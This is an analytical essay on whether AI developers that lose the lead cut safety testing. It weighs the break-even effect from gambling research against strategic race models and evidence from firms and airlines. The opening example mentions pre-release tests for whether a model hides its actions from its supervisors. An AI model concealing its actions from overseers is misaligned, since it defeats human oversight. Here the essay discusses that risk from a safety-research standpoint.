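# The break-even effect and laggards in the AI race: does falling behind lead to more safety risk?

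## The break-even effect and the argument about laggards

An AI company has sold the most capable model on the market for two years when a competitor overtakes it. Its next model is almost ready. The safety team has planned three months of testing to check, for instance, whether the model will hide its actions from the people supervising it or help someone carry out a cyberattack. Management cuts the testing to one month because a spring launch could put the company back in the lead.

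Some observers of AI competition expect this to happen often. They think a laggard, meaning a developer or state that is behind in AI capability, will accept more safety risk than the leader. Safety risk here means the chance that an AI system causes serious harm because someone reduced the precautions. It does not include the commercial risk that a rushed product sells badly.

One psychological explanation for the expected behaviour is the break-even effect, in which people who have suffered a loss are especially attracted to gambles that could restore their earlier position. If the managers in the example feel that attraction, they may take a risk that they would have refused while they were ahead. The argument claims both that laggards take more safety risk and that the break-even effect is the reason. The first claim could be true without the second, since the managers may have cut the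 testing because they calculated that it was worth the risk, without any special feeling about the lost lead. Even conclusive evidence of the effect among gamblers would not show how AI companies treat their safety tests.

### Counting from a reference point

The break-even effect grew out of work on prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often their present position, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. A value function describes how much each gain or loss matters to them. *Why are gainers more risk seeking* (2013) explains that this function is steeper for losses than for gains and flattens in both directions, so a gain or loss twice as large matters less than twice as much.

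The flattening makes people cautious about gains and bold about losses. A second $5 million adds less value than the first, so a sure $5 million looks better than an even chance of $10 million. Losing a second $5 million also hurts less than losing the first, which makes an even chance of losing $10 million look better than a sure loss of $5 million. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) define risk seeking as rejecting a sure thing for a gamble with an equal or lower expectation, which is the probability-weighted average payoff.

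In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a formula for the curve, in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson, who studied how earlier wins and losses affect later choices, used the example of a manager whose division has lost $10 million. In a simplified version of their example, she now chooses between a project that returns $5 million for certain and one with an even chance of returning $10 million or nothing. Both projects have an expected value of $5 million.

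| Where she counts from | Sure $5 million | Even chance of $10 million or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Today, after the loss | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Before the loss | −9.27 | −8.53 |

Counting from today, she sees two possible gains and prefers the certain one. Counting from before the loss, she sees the safe project as leaving her $5 million down, while the gamble leaves her either $10 million down or exactly even, and the gamble wins. The money is the same in both rows. (The calculation leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that covers how people distort probabilities.)

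In Thaler and Johnson's own version, the gamble has the higher expected value. A manager might choose it just for the better average return, so her choice would not by itself show risk seeking. Similarly, when a company ships early, nobody can tell whether it is a loss-driven gamble or an ordinary business decision without some idea of what its managers expected to gain.

### The exception that Thaler and Johnson found

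Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016) point out in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* that prospect theory doesn't specify how or when the reference point resets. Someone who lost $30 a minute ago might measure new gains and losses from what they had before that loss or from what they have now. Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied this in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* by offering people further bets after a gain or a loss.

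*Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a post on the trading blog Reading the Markets, gives the main figures from Thaler and Johnson's work. Of the people who had lost $30, 60 percent turned down an even chance to win or lose $9, while 77 percent of those who were $30 ahead took the same bet. Thaler and Johnson called the winners' behavior the house money effect, because they seemed to treat their winnings as the casino's money. Losing mostly made people more careful, but when a new gamble offered the chance to get back to even, about 70 percent took it. Thaler's later summary of the work gives somewhat different percentages, so these figures are best taken as approximate.

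The refusals fit poorly with the simple account in which people who have lost money keep measuring outcomes from where they started. Under the 1992 parameters, a person who is $30 down and measures this way should narrowly prefer taking the $9 bet, which has a value of −44.7, to refusing it, which has a value of −44.9. Someone who has written off the $30 and measures from their current position should refuse the bet, as most people did. So people seem to ignore a loss when the bet on offer cannot win it back, and to count it when the bet can. Thaler and Johnson proposed roughly this rule and called it quasi-hedonic editing.

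They also noticed that the size of the stake matters. A racegoer who is $30 down at the end of the day could bet $30 on an even-money favourite, but would go home $60 down if it lost. A $2 bet on a 15-to-1 outsider could also recover the $30, and would add only $2 to the loss if it failed. They suggest this is why losing bettors drift towards long shots.

This was fairly thin evidence for a general law of behaviour. Thaler and Johnson ran some experiments with real money, but Zhang (2008), in *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, objected that their findings rested on hypothetical surveys and small laboratory experiments. Zhang, then a student at Stanford, instead watched people play blackjack in Las Vegas. Both effects appeared in the bets, but the break-even effect mattered less in money terms, which Zhang attributed to limitations in the data.

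### Poker tables, racetracks and unsettled losses

Poker players' behaviour fits the break-even effect well. In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, Smith and colleagues (2009) found that experienced players typically play less cautiously after losing a big pot, evidently hoping to win the money back through luck. Skill does not seem to prevent this. In *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, Lambrecht (2023) analysed the most frequent players of two-person online poker tournaments and found that more skilled players were more likely to quit when ahead and keep playing when behind. Those who did this earned lower expected profits while they were trying to recover. However, Lambrecht classified players by whether they kept playing, not by how much they risked on each hand.

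By contrast, *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* (Suhonen and Saastamoinen, 2018) followed individual horse-race bettors from wager to wager and found that they played safe after losses but still preferred bets that could bring them back to even. Suhonen explained in a University of Eastern Finland press release that bettors can reduce their stake and choose their odds, so a smaller bet can still clear the day's losses if it wins. Wanting to break even therefore doesn't always lead people to take more risk. Experience doesn't always lead them to chase losses either. *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (Saastamoinen and Suhonen, 2018) found some indication, in a sample of 5,217 bettors, that experienced bettors became more cautious after losses than inexperienced ones.

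In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) offered a way to reconcile results like these. An investor whose shares have fallen has only a paper loss until she sells them, which settles the loss. Imas used new and existing data to show that people take less risk after a settled loss and more after a loss of the same size that is still open. On this view, settling a loss moves the reference point, so people no longer feel they have something to win back.

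The finding has been only partly replicated. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people, who could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One lucky number paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third throw, the experimenters either settled the balance by paying it out or left it open. People with settled losses staked 16 cents less on the last throw than people with open losses, compared with 38 in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with open losses did not raise their stakes. The bet was also worth on average about 17 percent more than its cost, so a high stake did not indicate risk seeking in the strict sense.

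Merkle and colleagues then tested 304 further participants on bets with symmetric outcomes and on bets that offered a likely small win against an unlikely large loss. The realization effect disappeared, and participants showed no measurable loss chasing. The researchers conclude that loss chasing seems limited to gambles with a small chance of a large win. They explain that a small win, however likely, cannot bring a loser back to even.

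Other laboratory results don't fit this pattern neatly. Schneider and colleagues gave 82 students a series of hypothetical even-odds gambles, which for some of them included a run of gambles that could only lose. Those students also took more risk on the ordinary gambles, even after the bad run ended, although no single bet would have recovered their losses. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, paid undergraduates and business students real money and found that most ignored the loss frame and judged each option by the net payment. People who reason that way have no loss to win back, at least for stakes of that size. The effect exists, but whether it appears depends heavily on the gamble and the person.

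### From a lost bet to a lost lead

None of these people ran an AI company, so applying the finding to AI companies requires an analogy. In the opening example, the company loses its lead, along with the customers and investors the lead attracted. The reference point is the company's position before the competitor overtook it. The gamble is to launch after one month of testing instead of three, and it succeeds if the company regains the lead.

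Some of this applies to AI companies. A lost lead is usually an open loss because it has no fixed date on which it becomes final, and managers can believe they will recover their position as long as another model is in training. Imas's result would then suggest that they will chase the loss. Schneider and colleagues also cite research on share prices in which people's reference points moved more readily after gains than after losses. If managers behave the same way, a company could keep measuring itself against its old lead long after the market has stopped doing so.

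Dropping two months of tests looks like the opposite of a long shot, because most of the time nothing goes wrong and the company gains two months, but occasionally something goes very wrong. Merkle and colleagues found no loss chasing with this type of bet. The same launch is also a long shot if the company is so far behind that only an early release that happens to be a great hit would restore the lead, and both descriptions may be true at once. But the closest thing in AI to a $2 bet on an outsider is probably a research bet, such as a modest investment in an untried model design, whose risk is mainly commercial.

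The horse-race results raise another difficulty, because a company that badly wants its lead back can try to regain it without cutting safety, for example by buying more computing power or hiring away a rival's researchers. Even a strong break-even effect would draw the company only to options that could restore its lead, so it would encourage shorter testing only if shorter testing could do that. Much depends on the capability gap, the distance in AI-building ability between the leader and the next competitor. Skipping two months of tests might close a six-week gap, but it would not close a gap of a year, and in that case Thaler and Johnson's more general finding that losers turn cautious would be the better guide. The University of Michigan's *Casino gambling* describes research with a somewhat similar result, in which casino customers kept betting through small losses and stopped once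 their losses passed a certain amount.

The weakest part of the analogy is the reference point. Thaler and Johnson's losers were down compared with their own earlier position. An AI company can fall behind even while its models improve and its revenue grows, because a rival improved faster. A company that has never led is also a laggard, but it has no earlier position to restore. If its managers measure themselves against the front-runner, they are pursuing a moving target, a situation that researchers have studied in firms under other names.

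This difference suggests a test for the break-even effect. If the effect is at work, former leaders should cut safety more than competitors that are equally far behind but never led, and mainly when they seem able to regain the lead. If laggards cut safety about equally whether or not they once led, the cause is probably something else.

A racegoer loses his own money on a bad bet, but when a company tests a model too briefly and the model then helps someone carry out an attack, many of the victims will have had no stake in the company. Rogue traders are a closer comparison than gamblers. Lambrecht mentions Nick Leeson, Kweku Adoboli and Jérôme Kerviel, who raised their positions after losses, with disastrous consequences for their employers. Those employers, however, had every reason to stop them. An AI company whose managers disregard harm to strangers has a reason to shorten its tests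 whether or not it has ever lost anything. In the race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams with no psychological bias give up safety for a better chance of winning.

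## Why a laggard may cut safety without any bias

Suppose two teams compete for a winner-take-all prize, and the trailing team expects to finish 10 points behind. If the leader's score is fixed and the laggard's follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 points, the laggard wins about 2 percent of the time. If it switches to a more variable method with the same average but a standard deviation of 15, it wins about 25 percent of the time. Even if the new method lowered its average score by 5 points, its chance would still be about 16 percent. The gamble helps the laggard because losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by 10. For a leader 10 points ahead of a fixed rival, the same switch would cut the chance of winning from 98 percent to 75.

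This calculation doesn't depend on a reference point, so a team that has never led should gamble as readily as one that lost the lead yesterday. People in tournament experiments often do take greater risks when they are unlikely to win, according to the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

But the gamble in this example risks only a bad score. To explain safety risk, we need a race in which teams can move faster by giving up precautions.

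### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

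A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ sets how much talent matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions.

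Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

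If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at full safety. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the rule is s = x/2. For example, a team with capability 0.8 may expect its rival to follow this rule. For s near the best choice, the team wins with probability 2(0.8 − s), and its AI then works with probability s. The team maximizes the product of these probabilities by choosing s = 0.4. The same calculation gives s = 0.2 for a team with capability 0.4.

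So the weaker team would cause a disaster 80 percent of the time if it won, compared with 60 percent for the stronger team. But the stronger team wins, with a score of 0.4 to the weaker team's 0.2. In this equilibrium the more capable team always has the higher score, so the weaker team never wins.

When every team knows every capability, the leader has to ask how careful it can be before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. Say the leader chooses safety s. To get in front, the second team must set its own safety just below s minus the capability gap, and its AI would then work with roughly that probability. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e when it does. The second team is indifferent when

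s(1 − e) = s − gap, which gives s = gap/e.

The leader takes just enough risk to keep the second team from overtaking it, because any further risk would gain it nothing. Once the gap is as large as e, the leader can take full precautions and still stay ahead.

With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the second team's capability is 0.7 instead, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 because its lead is smaller, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader's safety would be 0.4 in both cases.

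The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these overall chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 2/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Everyone's | 2/3 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Ignorance is safest in every column, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Lower enmity and a higher μ also reduce risk throughout. Whether teams should see each other's capabilities is less clear. When they can't, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means all its rivals must be weak too. When they can, the winner takes large risks if the top two teams are close in capability, and that remains fairly likely even when talent matters a lot.

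This model supports part of the argument about laggards, who do choose less safety for purely strategic reasons. But only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the most capable team always wins, so the laggard's own safety cuts never cause one. A close laggard raises the risk by pressuring the leader to cut safety, so anyone who watched only the second-place team would miss the cuts that could cause a disaster.

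### What changes when the laggard can win

I would not lean heavily on that conclusion if it depended on the best team winning every time, and it does.

 

In real research, a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number called decisiveness. The higher it is, the more reliably the better score wins. A laggard whose score is 0.1 lower wins about 38 percent of the time when decisiveness is 5, but less than 1 percent of the time when it is 50.

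As decisiveness grows without limit in Emery-Xu and colleagues' two-state model, the leader's safety is again gap/e, where e is enmity, and the laggard's is (1 − e) times that. At e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. At maximum enmity, the laggard takes no precautions. When luck plays a larger role in the race, the laggard's low safety starts to matter because its technology is sometimes used. But cutting corners also becomes a less reliable way to win, so both sides do less of it. The second effect is usually larger, and the researchers find that less decisive races are mostly safer.

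The role of luck also affects whether it is safer for states to see each other's capabilities. States that can see them may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6.

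They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, its choices add directly to the total risk. Each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful.

Their historical illustrations are weaker than the mathematics. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state racing because it wrongly thought it was behind, but it isn't much evidence that the state skimped on precautions, which is what the model is about.

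### Waiting, gambling and giving up

A laggard may also be able to wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft about races between states. They find that a laggard close to the leader's capability will cut corners if enmity is high. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds off on the risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a narrower gap raises the risk because it makes the leader more reckless.

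Some invented figures show why a laggard might behave this way. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, a laggard who waits has a 5 percent chance of winning, and deploying early adds a 20 percent chance of disaster.

| The laggard's situation | Chance of winning if it deploys early | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from deploying early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind, e = 0.9 | 30% | 0.145 | 0.35 |
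| Close behind, e = 0.2 | 30% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Far behind, e = 0.9 | 6% | 0.145 | 0.134 |

Only the first laggard should gamble. In general, deploying early is worthwhile when e times the extra chance of winning is greater than (1 − e) times the extra chance of disaster. At e = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so any increase in the chance of winning justifies any extra risk of disaster. This alarming result follows directly from treating a rival's success as equal to a catastrophe.

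*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and don't regard catastrophe as bad enough to pause, both race. With a wider gap, there is a middle range in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it is the clearest case in these models of a laggard taking a risk that the leader refuses. But if both states regard catastrophe as bad enough, the laggard pauses too.

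Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find an equilibrium in which the laggard always races and the leader may pause. But in their model the laggard's speed is fairly harmless in itself, because risk depends on how far the more advanced of the two firms is ahead of what safety research can handle. The laggard adds nothing to that risk until it catches up.

Whether a leader slows down depends heavily on what will happen once its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start earns 0.3448, so it races. The same leader would slow down if both firms would hold back once they were level. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer,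 because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Keeping rivals ignorant therefore looks sensible in a single-shot race but can be bad advice when firms watch and respond to each other.

More competitors generally make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an extra team adds to the danger except in some cases where teams know only their own capability and talent matters a lot. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. The results in the paper's abstract concern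 the number of firms and the resources each one has, not differences between leaders and laggards, but they show that a firm can join a race it expects to be harmful without trying to recover an earlier loss.

### Telling strategy from bias

Comparing a fallen leader with a laggard that never led is a fair test of the break-even effect only if both face the same gap, prize and enmity. Under the strategic account, they should then choose the same level of safety, so if the fallen leader took more risk, that would point to the break-even effect. This test is an inference from the two theories, and none of these race models includes it.

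The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest to an AI race. They paired 338 people online to play rival companies that chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings. The player who got furthest won a prize.

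People who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, and their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The evidence on position is weak, though. It comes from exploratory analysis, and the main estimate, which applies after both players had chosen Safe, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor, as people tended to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe.

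The players who were behind also had a good strategic reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments from Unsafe development at no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player with no feelings about falling behind should have done much the same.

Their records of each round might still allow a rough version of the test, by comparing players who had lost a lead with players the same distance behind who had never led. But players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, and those who chose it in the first round also tended to choose it later. Former leaders might therefore choose Unsafe more often because they always had, rather than because they lost the lead. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start, take it away, and compare them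 with players who began the same distance behind.

The comparison is harder with real companies. A former leader may have more computing power or more impatient investors than a newcomer, and either could change how much it gains from saving a month on testing. Enmity complicates the comparison even more. If managers hate a rival's success because that rival took their lead, their resentment will appear in the model as a high e, and a bias will look like strategy. Researchers would need to measure enmity separately rather than infer it from how much risk the company took.

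The break-even effect does not explain why a company that has lost nothing would gamble, but in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader that can see a rival closing in also drops its precautions. If leaders and laggards both cut their testing as the gap narrows, competition explains more of the cuts than the break-even effect does.

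## Whether findings about individuals carry over to firms and states

Most of the gamblers in the break-even studies decided alone and about their own money. A decision to shorten safety tests at an AI company may involve a testing team, several executives and a board, and a government's decision may involve several ministries. Predicting those decisions from the gamblers' behavior requires assuming that managers and ministers are as drawn to winning back losses, and that this still affects what they decide as a group.

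Managers seem to show something like the break-even effect. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) asked managers from the United States, Canada and Europe to choose between options such as a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. The target was zero, so only the gamble could reach it. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 71 percent were risk seeking below the target. Among those who made company decisions with millions of dollars at stake, 55 percent were, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

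The researchers then told the 75 managers in that group that a loss of $20 million might bankrupt the company. When the possible outcomes included this loss, 48 of them were risk averse, up from 34. The reported statistics imply that 21 became cautious and 7 went the other way. The paper's abstract reads as if 64 percent switched to caution, but that figure includes many managers who were already cautious.

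These choices were hypothetical. *Averting risk in the face of large losses* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2006) used real money that students had earned in a quiz four months earlier. In one treatment, 34 students chose between losing 80 percent of a sum for certain and taking an 80 percent chance of losing all of it. 91 percent gambled when the sum was €3, but only 37 percent did when it was €90. Choices about small losses may therefore be a poor guide to decisions that could ruin a company.

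Managers of an AI company should test a model for longer if they think a disastrous release would ruin the company. But if they think another six months in second place would ruin it, launching early may look like the cautious choice.

### Committees, jobs and other people's money

Groups don't reliably correct their members' biases. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, studied how several biases, including risk seeking after losses, operate in the small groups that often make foreign policy. In the Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer says group deliberation seems unlikely to reduce this kind of risk taking. His co-author Carly Wayne adds that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push policy in a hawkish direction.

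A formal review can do more than a discussion if the reviewers can delay a launch and have nothing to gain from launching. Reviewers who own shares in the company and worry about the same competitor are a weaker check.

Executives may also cut safety work to protect their own jobs. Gentry and Shen (2012), in *The Impacts of Performance Relative to Analyst Forecasts and Analyst Coverage*, propose that managers under pressure to meet analysts' forecasts cut research and development (R&D), especially when missing the forecasts has put their jobs at greater risk. They treat these managers as risk averse. Like R&D, safety testing is an immediate expense with a later benefit, and that benefit may go unnoticed. A manager who is cautious about her job may therefore cut safety testing too.

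Executive pay might have the opposite effect, since a manager whose share options have lost their value has a personal loss to win back. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of 205 studies, found that performance-based pay made no significant difference to how strongly firms reacted to poor results. However, it compared studies that included such pay as a variable with studies that did not, rather than companies that pay large bonuses with companies that pay small ones, so the question remains fairly open.

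A company's debts can give its owners a reason to take what looks just like a break-even gamble. Suppose a company has assets of $90 million and debts of $100 million. If it closes today, its creditors take everything and its owners get nothing. A project with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $40 million loses money on average, but it gives the owners an even chance of ending up with $20 million. They should take the gamble even if they don't care about recovering past losses. An indebted AI laggard could be in the same position, and its recklessness would then reflect its finances rather than its psychology.

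### Two theories that researchers merged

Organizational researchers have their own account of how firms respond to falling short, the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963. In this theory, a firm judges its results against an aspiration level, the performance it regards as satisfactory, which it bases on its own past results or those of its peers. When results fall below that level, managers look for a solution, usually a simple one close to the problem. Cyert and March called this problemistic search, and it need not involve any risk.

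Later researchers noticed the resemblance to prospect theory and began to treat a result below the aspiration level as a loss and the firm's response as a gamble. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015) object in *Disentangling Risk and Change* that this assumed, without testing, that risk-taking and change have the same causes. Prospect theory explains why a person takes risks, while the behavioral theory explains why an organization changes. A firm can change its supplier without taking much risk, and it can take more risk by changing nothing while its market shifts.

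Kacperczyk and colleagues separated risk-taking from change in general, using records of 3,225 US mutual funds from 1980 to 2006. Managers whose funds trailed other funds at the same firm tended to take more risk. When they trailed funds at other firms, they tended to make changes that were not necessarily risky. The researchers' explanation is that managers who do worse than their colleagues fear for their own jobs, but see doing worse than outsiders as the firm's problem. Risky changes were most common among managers who trailed their colleagues but were ahead of outside funds.

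This result complicates the argument about laggards. An AI company that trails a competitor resembles a fund that trails outside funds, so the result suggests that the company is more likely to reorganize or change its research direction than to launch a dangerous model. The pressure to take risks might be greater inside a leading company where two teams compete for the same computing power. Still, a fund manager can usually buy riskier shares without asking a board. The head of an AI company may also lose her job because a rival's model is better, so her problem is harder to separate from the company's than it is for someone running one fund among many.

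### Repairing the gap or protecting what is left

Even if a firm treats poor results as a loss, researchers disagree about what it will do next. Some predict that managers will see a gap they can repair and take risks to repair it. Others predict threat rigidity, in which a threatened organization falls back on familiar routines. Under stress, its managers consider less information and fewer options, so they may never come up with a bold plan. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies showing that performance below the aspiration level affected firms' risk taking. Four pointed to more risk taking and two to less.

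Audia and Greve thought that whether poor performance leads a firm to take more risks depends on what its managers focus on. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take risks to close the gap, while those who focus on the survival point, the performance at which the firm fails, avoid risks that could bring the firm closer to it. A big firm can absorb several bad years, so Audia and Greve expected its managers to take more risks.

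One study tested how poor performance affected investment at 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using 178 yearly observations. The smallest firm had 538 employees and the largest 78,104. As return on equity fell further below a firm's own recent record, the smallest firms slowed their investment in machinery and the largest sped it up. When the study used return on assets and a broader measure of factory expansion, small firms still slowed their expansion, but large ones showed no clear reaction. The analysis controlled for cash flow, so a shortage of cash alone does not explain why small firms held back. *Constrained Growth*, a study of US railroads, found that poor performance held back expansion at firms with little operating experience or legitimacy.

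In a sample of only eleven shipbuilders, a firm's expansion was affected when it fell below its own past results, but falling below the average of other shipbuilders had no significant effect. If AI companies behaved the same way, a company that lost its lead would react and one that had always been second would not, much as the break-even effect suggests. But Audia and Greve note that radio stations, which resemble one another more than shipyards do, respond strongly to their peers' results. AI developers sell similar products and appear on the same public rankings, so they are probably more like radio stations than shipbuilders.

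Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Motivation and Ability* that a larger shortfall makes managers more willing to take risks but leaves the firm with fewer resources to do so. They therefore expect the most risk taking at a moderate distance below the aspiration level, and their data on firms entering foreign markets fit this. In less concentrated industries, the estimated chance of entering a new market rose from about 6 percent just below the aspiration level to 9 percent at a moderate shortfall, then fell almost to zero at larger ones. *Influence of underperformance duration on firms' responses to performance feedback* reports a similar pattern in Chinese manufacturers' R&D spending.

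In the race models, distant laggards also hold back, but because they are unlikely to win. In Ref and colleagues' account, these laggards still want to gamble but lack the money, so a new investor could quickly change their behaviour.

In concentrated industries, where a few firms hold most of the market, the chance of foreign entry peaked at 18 percent, and at a larger shortfall. The supplement to *Motivation and Ability* attributes the difference to high profits, weak competition and slow, predictable changes in technology. The AI industry does not fit that description well, so the result may not apply to it, even though a handful of companies lead.

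The supplement also shows how much managers differ. In one experiment, 289 people with management experience divided a firm's money between a safe option and a risky one at several levels of shortfall. Until the firm came close to failure, about 19 percent took steadily more risk as its position worsened, and 8 percent took steadily less. The largest group, about 33 percent, took more risk at first and then less. How a laggard responds to falling behind may therefore depend on which kind of manager is in charge.

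Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, pooled 113 studies and concluded that the effects of performance feedback vary with the kind of feedback, the action and the firm's circumstances. In the 205 studies behind *Unfinished business*, firms acted more as their results fell further below the aspiration level, but the average correlation was only −0.076. That accounts for about 0.6 percent of the variation in what firms do, so knowing that a company has missed its target helps very little in predicting what it will do next.

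Most of this research measures investment, R&D, acquisitions or other strategic changes rather than safety, and some of these are doubtful measures even of commercial risk. Bromiley, Rau and Zhang (2017), in *Is R&D Risky?*, compared R&D spending with eleven indicators of firm risk in samples of 1,907 to 3,908 firms and found no consistent positive relationship. A shipyard that buys new cranes in a bad year risks its own money, but the purchase doesn't show whether it has stopped inspecting the old ones.

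### Airlines, where researchers can count accidents

Airlines are a better comparison because they must balance safety against cost and because US authorities record their accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate the following year. Applied to the early-1980s average of 3.42 accidents per million departures, that is a drop to 3.17.

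The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it doesn't just reflect the difference between well-run and badly run airlines. It seemed strongest among the smaller carriers in her sample, and the largest showed no clear link. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the shipbuilding results, in which small firms turned cautious. Both results could hold if a small firm in trouble cuts both expansion and maintenance, which would be cautious with money but would leave passengers bearing some of the risk.

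Rose's results support the claim that struggling firms are less safe, but they don't show that anyone was trying to break even. She points out that an airline may be unable to borrow for safety investments, or may have less to lose as it approaches bankruptcy. She could not distinguish between these explanations with her data.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were very close to its target, which depended on its recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that results were above or below the target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously sacrifice safety to meet the target, but he thinks people take risks to reach goals without realizing it.

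Airlines just below their targets had more accidents, which is the closest any of the airline results comes to the break-even effect. A small saving on safety can lift an airline to its target if it is just short, but not if it is far below. Yet airlines just above their targets also had more accidents, even though they had no shortfall to make up. Fear of falling below the target would better explain the accidents in both groups. In an AI race, the equivalent would be a close second and a narrow leader both cutting back on safety tests.

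Struggling airlines can also react more strongly to a safety problem than profitable ones. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, describes their research on what airlines did with their fleets after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Less profitable airlines were more likely to replace the suspect models, even though replacing a fleet is expensive. Gaba and Greve think managers at these airlines feared that the company would not survive another accident or the bad publicity.

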